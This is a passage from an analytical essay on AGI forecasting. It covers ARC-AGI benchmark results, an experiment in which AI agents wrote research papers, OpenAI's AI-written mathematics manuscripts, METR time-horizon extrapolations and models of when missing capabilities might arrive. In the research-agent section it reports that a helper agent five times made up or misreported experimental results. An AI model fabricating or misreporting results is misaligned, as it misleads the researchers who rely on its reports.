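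How much these substitutes can do matters more than whether they count as "real" learning. A company that retrains its models every few months is, as a whole, a system that learns continually, with people doing part of the work. The persistent gap would then make expanding into new fields more expensive, since each would need its own project. If AI systems could run those projects cheaply, the gap could remain without mattering much.

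### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI test series is the best public record of how long such gaps last. AI researcher François Chollet designed the first test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

- ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.
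- ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but uses harder puzzles, for example ones that combine several rules or where a rule changes with the context.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a small game without instructions. The player must find out what each action does, what the aim is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players, who can solve every game.

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of these to general causal reasoning, because the player has to act in order to learn how the game works.

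| Test | Date | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the last two scores, which come from the same model on the same day. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier scores. The other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's context.

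Those 37 points are some of the best evidence that substitutes for memory can work. Better handling of the game's record took the model from mediocre to nearly perfect. But a game is much shorter than a career, and the test doesn't require the player to remember the game a month later.

A weakness can also vanish quickly. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott still listed ARC puzzles among the tasks that models did worse than people. They suspected poor visual perception more than poor reasoning, because an engineer had found that enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic made models do much worse. Nine months later, the leading score on ARC-AGI-2 was above 90%. Models had taken about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and little more than one on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from almost no points to most of those available in six months. On the optimistic reading, each new gap closes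 faster because models are getting better at unfamiliar problems in general.

But the same scores fit the persistent gap case, in which developers learn each test after it appears. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of ARC-AGI-1 but scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. What it had learned from the grids in the first test barely helped with the games in the third, at least by a measure that penalizes wasted actions. The intervals may have shortened only because AI companies now spend more and take these tests more seriously. Although the games used for scoring are private, developers know the format and can build thousands of similar games for practice.

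The near-zero scores at launch are weaker evidence than they look, because test designers search for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A new test therefore starts near zero however general the models have become. A better measure is how hard it is to find tasks that are easy for people but that the best models fail. If the search keeps getting harder, the gap between people and models is shrinking. It isn't shrinking if designers can still find such tasks quickly, even if models score close to 100% on every published test.

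Byrnes could also accept a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without giving up his view. The ability he says is missing takes months to appear, in a field with no practice games, so a test of it would have to last about that long.

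## Can today's systems question their own assumptions and do original research?

A perfect memory would be of little use to a system that spent months in an unfamiliar field if it never noticed that its understanding of the field was wrong. Noticing this and building a better understanding is meta-level epistemic reasoning. Researchers look for it by running short tests of whether a model knows its own limits and by giving models real research to do.

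### Confidence and repair

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is easier than it sounds. The machine in the factory example stops on 20% of days, so a manager who predicted a 20% chance of a stop every morning would be perfectly calibrated, even if they mistakenly believed for years that the lamp caused the stops.

Knowing which particular answers are wrong is more useful than being well calibrated overall. Suppose an AI agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and gives each one a 90% chance of success. It is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who wants to find the ten failures has to check all 100 tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention their own earlier tests, in which leading models succeeded more often than older ones but were still poor at telling their successes from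 their failures. So greater skill hasn't automatically made models good at recognizing their own failures.

Models sometimes detect that they are stuck. According to Scientific American, the experimental OpenAI model that reached gold level at the 2025 Olympiad gave no answer to the sixth problem, which it couldn't solve.

But a model can recognize that an answer is doubtful without being able to find a better one. Researchers at Epoch AI came closer to testing whether models can improve a failing approach when they gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a complex board game and a scratchpad for writing down lessons. Kirgis and colleagues report that the models played no better after 30 trials. A person who kept losing would probably start to doubt their strategy. The models may not have done so, or they may have drawn sensible lessons and been too weak to apply them. All three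 are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which did much better at learning the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions.

Models also tend to accept the premise of a request. They still fall for trick questions in SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test, although they get nearly everything right on far more technical tests in fields such as software engineering. A solver can usually answer a trick question soon after spotting the trick, but a scientist who spots a false premise still has to find out what is true.

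### Two papers that the authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues studied the whole research process. They found two teams who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper, which the original team then graded. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or looked it up, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

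Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions for six days each. For each question, it had $3,000 of computing credit for its own thinking, more credit for experiments, and full access to the web. One question was how LLM personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from a model's training data, a problem called distribution shift, for models that make predictions from tables.

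The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU software environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for practical matters such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nearly all the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones.

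The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found its choice of experiments bizarre and its writing so hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done.

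Much of the trouble came from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Suppose a good idea would show a clear effect in a small experiment only 30% of the time, and a bad idea would seem to show one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, someone who gave the idea even odds beforehand should now give it

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

The agents treated results like this as refutations. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so they threw out the best ones first and ended up with the dullest. One had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then never changed direction again.

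Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. This reviewer warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts found.

| Paper | The human expert's objection | The agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked. | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case. |
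| Personas | One measure may be circular. | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness. |
| Shift detector | A few failed signals don't show that every signal would fail. | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage. |
| Shift detector | The paper adds little to earlier work. | The result largely confirms what people already believed. |

The reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have launched fresh copies that had no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start over. Both agents finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

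They were much better at catching mistakes within a plan. When a replication seemed to overturn the detector paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Five times, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two rejected papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The task also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing couldn't simply report that. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. They reran the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one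 properly.

The researchers disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into a first view. If it is lock-in, developers might fix it easily by making agents start from scratch at set times. A lack of creativity would be harder to fix, because an agent that started over would still have no better ideas.

### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI now works on questions with no known answers. More than 600 of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 open problems that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, considers important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

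GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 1, 548 and 571 each cost more than $300 to solve, so the official score of 3% depends a good deal on where Epoch AI set the cost limit. But spending more didn't help with most of the set. All 172 of Epoch AI's attempts on the remaining problems failed, including those in the benchmark run. Across all the problems, the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Writing proofs in Lean also adds work. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while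 the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a result that the paper could cite.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a newer, unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They claim full or partial solutions to open problems across most of mathematics. One claims to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies that there are none above 1/2. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service.

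Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If each group of results came from one problem, the success rate would be about one in eleven, but OpenAI may have held back results it thought minor. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until others can use the model.

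Epoch AI's problems give an outside check on the release. Bloom chose the 68 problems for their difficulty, and two months later, by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI's work didn't follow Epoch AI's fixed budget, so 17 isn't comparable with Astra's score of two.

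### How much of it has anyone checked?

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it published them. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on that manuscript. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

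In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Engadget reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group hasn't endorsed them.

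Asking another model isn't a very useful way to check a result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, which it called a serious hallucination. The model may have been right, or it may have rejected the claim only because it was surprising.

AI is getting faster at formally checking proofs. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups, and says it found 96 small, correctable errors in 47 published papers. AI can therefore find mistakes that human experts have missed,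 at least where every step has to follow from the last.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

A system with a reliable checker can try many ideas and keep those that pass, so it doesn't need good judgement about which are sound. If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The failures cost money but do no other harm.

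More searching helps less without a reliable checker. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 ideas and ten are right. Lean would pass the ten and reject the rest. Reviewers who accept every good idea and only 5% of the bad ones would pass about 60, five out of six of them wrong. If the system proposed ten times as many ideas, the reviewers would pass ten times as many, with the same share of errors.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were in the second position. Their reviewers rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether the reviewers could have recognised a good one. A reviewer that reliably recognised good research could be useful for training, since developers could reward the work it approved. One of the researchers behind OpenAI's Olympiad model told Scientific American that many of the tasks on the way to AGI will be loosely specified, with answers that are hard to judge.

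Even in mathematics, the checker covers only part of the work. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, and to judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of ten earlier results from Astra. Someone also has to choose the problems. OpenAI prompted the model to solve each one even if it was open, so the model didn't have to decide whether it was worth trying. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also came up with some of the questions it answered, because these are so specific, or go so far against expert opinion, that they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the model did invent good questions, many critics would find that more surprising than the proofs.

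It is also unclear how new the ideas in the proofs are. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Astra's ten results of August 2026 were real advances, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. This doesn't count much against Astra, since most human proofs also build on existing ideas.

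The results bear on Ruthenis's claim that LLMs can only recombine what they have learned. He endorsed a test in which a model trained on old material would have to rediscover a long chain of later mathematics. Epoch AI's test is similar in that nobody had solved any of the problems when the models finished training. But even a proof that is very hard to find may need no chain of new concepts. Mathematicians will have to study the proofs to see whether the models invented ideas that others can use. So far, many of the manuscripts are hard to read even for specialists. A colleague of Lee's tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

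### Deciding what to measure

In experimental science, a researcher has to decide what to measure before there are any results to check. Both of the rejected AI papers went wrong at this step, when choosing their data. While a theorem is either proved or not, there is no agreed definition of a personality trait or a shift in a dataset, and a researcher who chooses a poor measure can get accurate results that aren't useful.

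In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group's account is right, people had already decided the system was worth studying and what to look for, though Claude's analysis may still have added something. Outsiders can check whether an enzyme works, but they can't tell from that who had the idea. To assess Claude's part, they would need to see what the researchers had told it and when.

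AI companies publish figures on their own research, which also mixes human and machine judgement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

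These figures are consistent with the two rejections. A supervisor who picks a clear question, notices a dead end on the second day and sends the agent back is supplying much of what Opus 4.8 lacked. Anthropic's models may also have improved since then. But outsiders can't verify the companies' numbers. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this work.

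The rise from under 1% to 26% may partly come from all-or-nothing counting, like some of the jumps on benchmarks. If Claude's share of the decisions in a project went from 45% to 55%, that project might go from not counting to counting in full.

### Which of the four abilities have appeared?

The evidence is strongest for the first ability, noticing a failed prediction. The research agents abandoned claims that their experiments contradicted, and they didn't hide the results. But the system they worked in repeatedly prompted them to check their work, and models judge their own success less reliably without such help.

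Today's systems can also find small faulty assumptions, such as a bug, a wrong statistic or a step in a proof that doesn't follow. They seem to have more trouble with larger ones. When the detector agent's reviewer practically told it what was wrong with its conclusion, the agent reworded the conclusion.

The agents look even weaker at choosing informative tests. They ran many experiments, but a small artificial dataset often can't distinguish a bad idea from a good one that needs more data. They didn't fail at this entirely, since GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a dataset with real distribution shift, which Opus 4.8 mostly hadn't done.

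The evidence on forming new concepts is the hardest to interpret. Some of the 2026 proofs may contain new concepts, and it will be good evidence that they do if mathematicians start using those concepts in their own work. The two research papers contained nothing comparable. Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

None of the four has a record long enough to show whether it improves smoothly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero on Epoch AI's Erdős set, so their scores can't show any progress between them. Formalising proofs has sped up about ninefold in two months, but that is progress in checking mathematics, where systems could already detect their errors most easily. There are only scattered comparisons for research as a whole. With extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote better papers and reviewed the literature more thoroughly,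 but it made the same basic mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which would at least add a second data point.

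## How does each answer change a forecast of AGI?

Nobody has tracked AI systems' ability to question their own assumptions for long enough to establish a trend. Forecasters therefore extrapolate a measure with a longer record, most often METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This is reasonable in the gradual case, because general causal reasoning should improve along with the other skills that long tasks require. In the threshold and persistent gap cases, the time horizon could keep following its past trend without indicating when AGI will arrive.

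### Extending the trend

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between the two is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

How long that takes depends on which past growth rate you expect to continue. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024, and several later estimates of the recent pace are about four months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and about ten if it doubles every 3.5 months.

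Counting from March 2026, the trend would reach month-long tasks in about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, 13.5 months at four months per doubling and 22 months at 196 days per doubling. Those dates range from January 2027 to January 2028. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and a chart by the writer Dror Poleg gives doubling times from a later results file: 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. At 129 days per doubling, the trend would reach month-long tasks in May 2027.

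### Why METR distrusts its highest figures

METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half.

To locate that point, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's best guess was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. This uncertainty is why METR warns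 about values above 16 hours.

A horizon at 50% success is also much longer than one at 80%. The 80% figure for Mythos was about four hours, a quarter of its 50% figure, as the formula gives when b is 1. The same curve would put its 90% horizon at 1.8 hours and its 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

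Letting an unreliable model try again helps only with some tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens any forecast that fits one straight line to the whole history, but it doesn't make recent progress look worse. On the figures Lee quotes, models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, mostly through the easy stretch, and only 14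 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

METR has since replaced the part of the test that ran out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing such tests is much closer to meta-level epistemic reasoning than fixing a program is.

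### From tidy tasks to real work

METR never claimed that its time horizon measures whole jobs. The people it times are skilled but new to the project, so they are slower than someone who already knows it. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Nathan Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes are rarely penalized and that the tasks rarely involve dealing with other people. He considers the tasks so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about AI replacing human workers.

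Data from inside AI companies now provide better evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of the longest real research tasks that agents complete at least 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

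A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, doubling every four months, the gap would delay the forecast by about 20 months. The table applies the same arithmetic to several goals.

| Start | Goal | 89 days per doubling | Four months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% (March 2026) | Working month at 50% | 10 months | 13.5 months | 22 months |
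| 16 hours at 50% (March 2026) | Working year (2,000 hours) at 50% | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| 4 hours at 80% (March 2026) | Working month at 80% | 16 months | 21.5 months | 35 months |
| 16 minutes of real work at 80% (October 2026) | Working month at 80% | 27 months | 37 months | 60 months |

The last row runs from early 2029 to late 2031. Naam would consider even that optimistic, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. But OpenAI warns that such data can hide progress, because people give better models harder work. According to OpenAI figures summarised in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Progress on real tasks is therefore continuing,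 but from a much lower level than METR's chart suggests.

### If the pace changes

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. AI might shorten it by speeding up AI research, and there is now some evidence of that. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that AI caused most of the speedup.

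Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several caveats to the finding. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

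A small change in each doubling matters a lot over a long forecast. Take the 9.3 doublings between 16 minutes of real work and a working month, and let the first take four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

4 × (1 − 0.9^9.3) / 0.1 ≈ 25 months

instead of 37. If each takes 10% more, the total is 57 months. Two forecasters who agree about today's systems and today's pace could therefore be nearly three years apart, and both could belong to the gradual case.

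The Anthropic data also give a reason to prefer the gradual case for the abilities that the index measures. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress shows a continuing acceleration when unreleased models are included. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) From the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

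These calculations don't cover AGI itself, which would also have to do work unlike software. The comparison below assumes that, in the gradual case, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. This is a guess, though the last row of the table makes it defensible.

### A threshold somewhere ahead

If general causal reasoning appears only at a threshold, forecasters can't date AGI from the trend in domain competence, because competence can double many times without such reasoning appearing. They have to start without knowing where the threshold is.

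Suppose the ability appears once training runs use enough computing power, and the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere in the next five factors of ten. That range runs from today's largest training runs to runs 100,000 times as large. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year. Each year then covers log₁₀(5), or about 0.7, of a factor of ten, and the chance of crossing the threshold in any one year is

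0.7 / 5 = 14 percentage points

By the end of 2030, four years from now, the total is 56%. It reaches 100% early in 2034, but only because the example assumes the threshold is within range. If there were a 30% chance that the threshold was beyond that range or didn't exist, the total for 2030 would be 39%.

The growth of compute matters just as much. If compute grows threefold a year, the chance by the end of 2030 falls to 38%. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) cites Epoch AI's prediction that growth will slow because of its cost. But if better algorithms tripled what each unit of compute could achieve every year, on top of fivefold growth in compute, the chance would rise to 94%.

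People would get little warning of a jump. If a developer trained three new models a year, each would have slightly less than a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. Somebody who predicted before every run that the next model would be much like the last would be right about 95% of the time, and that record would make a correct warning harder to believe. Researchers have found internal signs that precede sudden changes in small networks. Similar signs might help, but nobody knows what to look for with general causal reasoning.

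### Waiting for a new idea

In the persistent gap case, AGI requires a method that is either not yet invented or not yet recognised. In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common conclusion that AGI must therefore be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer you should expect it to continue.

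Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and therefore expects the next idea of that size in about nine more, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. His figures agree with a simple formula. Suppose t years have passed since the last big idea and you are looking at a random moment in the wait for the next one. The fraction u of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the whole wait is t/u. The next idea comes within x years if t/u is at most t + x, which means that u is at least t/(t + x). The chance of that is

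1 − t/(t + x) = x/(x + t)

With t = 9, the chance reaches 25% after 3 years, 50% after 9 and 75% after 27. By the end of 2030 it is 4/13, or 31%. There is a 10% chance that the wait lasts more than 81 years.

The result depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. Alexander lists earlier advances, and each gives a different t.

| Missing idea is as big as | Years since (t) | Chance by the end of 2030 | Even odds after |
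|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 67% | 2 years |
| Training chatbots on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 50% | 4 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 31% | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 20% | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 6% | 59 years |

Khoja and Hiscott think long-term memory needs one breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models, which would put them in the top row. Alexander places the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accepts deep learning but not LLMs, near the transformer. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, expects AGI to combine it with something else, so his view fits one of the lower rows. People who agree that "LLMs aren't enough" can therefore differ tenfold on the chance that the missing idea arrives by 2030.

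The next advance as large as the transformer could also greatly improve machine vision without improving causal reasoning. If half of such advances would produce general causal reasoning, the chance of getting it by 2030 drops to about 15%, or slightly more, since a second advance could follow quickly.

Two ideas could be missing instead of one. If researchers look for both at once and the searches are independent, the chance of having both by the end of 2030 is 0.31², or just under 10%, and the median wait rises from 9 years to 22. This possibility seems to me a more serious problem for the argument than the choice of t, because previous systems have often turned out to lack more than one thing. The first reasoning models, for example, needed both a pretrained language model and a way to train it on its own reasoning.

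A new idea also takes time to become a working system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that most of those years were spent scaling up, and that the computers needed for that now exist. A two-year delay would still cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 31% to 18%, and a five-year delay would cut it to zero.

AI could speed up the search for a new method. If it made research twice as fast, researchers would do eight years' work in four, and the chance would rise to 8/17, or 47%. But the speed-up METR measured was on well-defined work, whereas finding a new method depends more on choosing what to try. OpenAI's researchers say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though one who worked on initial training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

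Alexander also argues that companies won't look seriously for new methods until LLMs stop improving. He expects that they will then try every idea they already have, and that the confusion will last a few months. His argument is convincing if LLMs do stop improving, but less so for the version of the gap that Byrnes describes, in which LLMs keep getting better at what they already do, as chess engines have. Companies could then keep making money from LLMs for years without much reason to look elsewhere.

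Lindy's law is best treated as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the search, but it does show that "we need a new paradigm" is a poor reason to rule out AGI this decade. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. The formula alone would give such a low figure only if researchers had already been searching for about 7,000 years.

### How fast would the new method improve?

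Bouchard's confidence is based mostly on how long it would take to get from a new idea to AGI. Even if someone proposed the right method tomorrow, Bouchard thinks it would be extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied by asking what people would have said about LLMs in 2018, when they were just a research paper or two. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs, which were solving Olympiad problems. Byrnes added that a new method would start with far more computing power and better software than LLMs did. Bouchard answered that the comparison doesn't help either way, because LLMs have already taken more than seven years if they do lead to AGI, and if they don't, their rapid progress is no evidence that another method would reach AGI. Another participant, titotal, doubted that tools designed for today's networks would be much use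 for a very different method.

Bouchard's reply is fair, but it doesn't support odds of less than one in a thousand. Later results have also weakened some of Bouchard's other evidence. In October 2025, Bouchard suggested asking an LLM to play a video game it had never seen, and was sure it would fail. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra was solving most of the games in ARC-AGI-3.

Byrnes himself expects something much faster than the LLM precedent. He thinks a brain-like method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years, and possibly within a single training run. He has three main reasons:

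- LLMs got useful quickly by imitating human writing. A method that had to work things out for itself would struggle for a long time before it did anything LLMs couldn't, so most of the work would be over by the time people noticed it. AlphaZero is his model here. It was hard to build a program that taught itself to play as well as a good human, but easy to carry on from there.
- The human brain shows that some learning method can do all this, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Byrnes infers that the method is fairly simple, and guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch.
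- Once researchers understood the brain's basic method, they could quickly borrow its other tricks from a huge existing literature on neuroscience.

Critics question each step. A compact genome can produce a very complicated brain, so the method may have many parts that people will find one at a time. The estimate of computing power is also extremely low. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds, though Byrnes thinks much of the brain's machinery is unnecessary for AGI. Others expect the missing piece to be an addition to LLMs, such as a way of learning on the job. In that case, people would probably see LLMs learn badly on the job before they learned well.

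Byrnes answers the last objection by arguing that the method would improve slowly only if some obstacle let a system do impressive work but kept it from doing much better for years, and he can't think of one. Slow feedback from the real world, which Richens and colleagues discuss, is a plausible candidate. It would hold back a system that needed to run a business more than one that needed to write better software.

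Byrnes's argument makes a fast rise credible, but his two-year upper limit holds only if nearly all of his assumptions about the brain are right. He has suggested that the method will arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025, a range that Lindy's law could easily produce.

### Combining the cases

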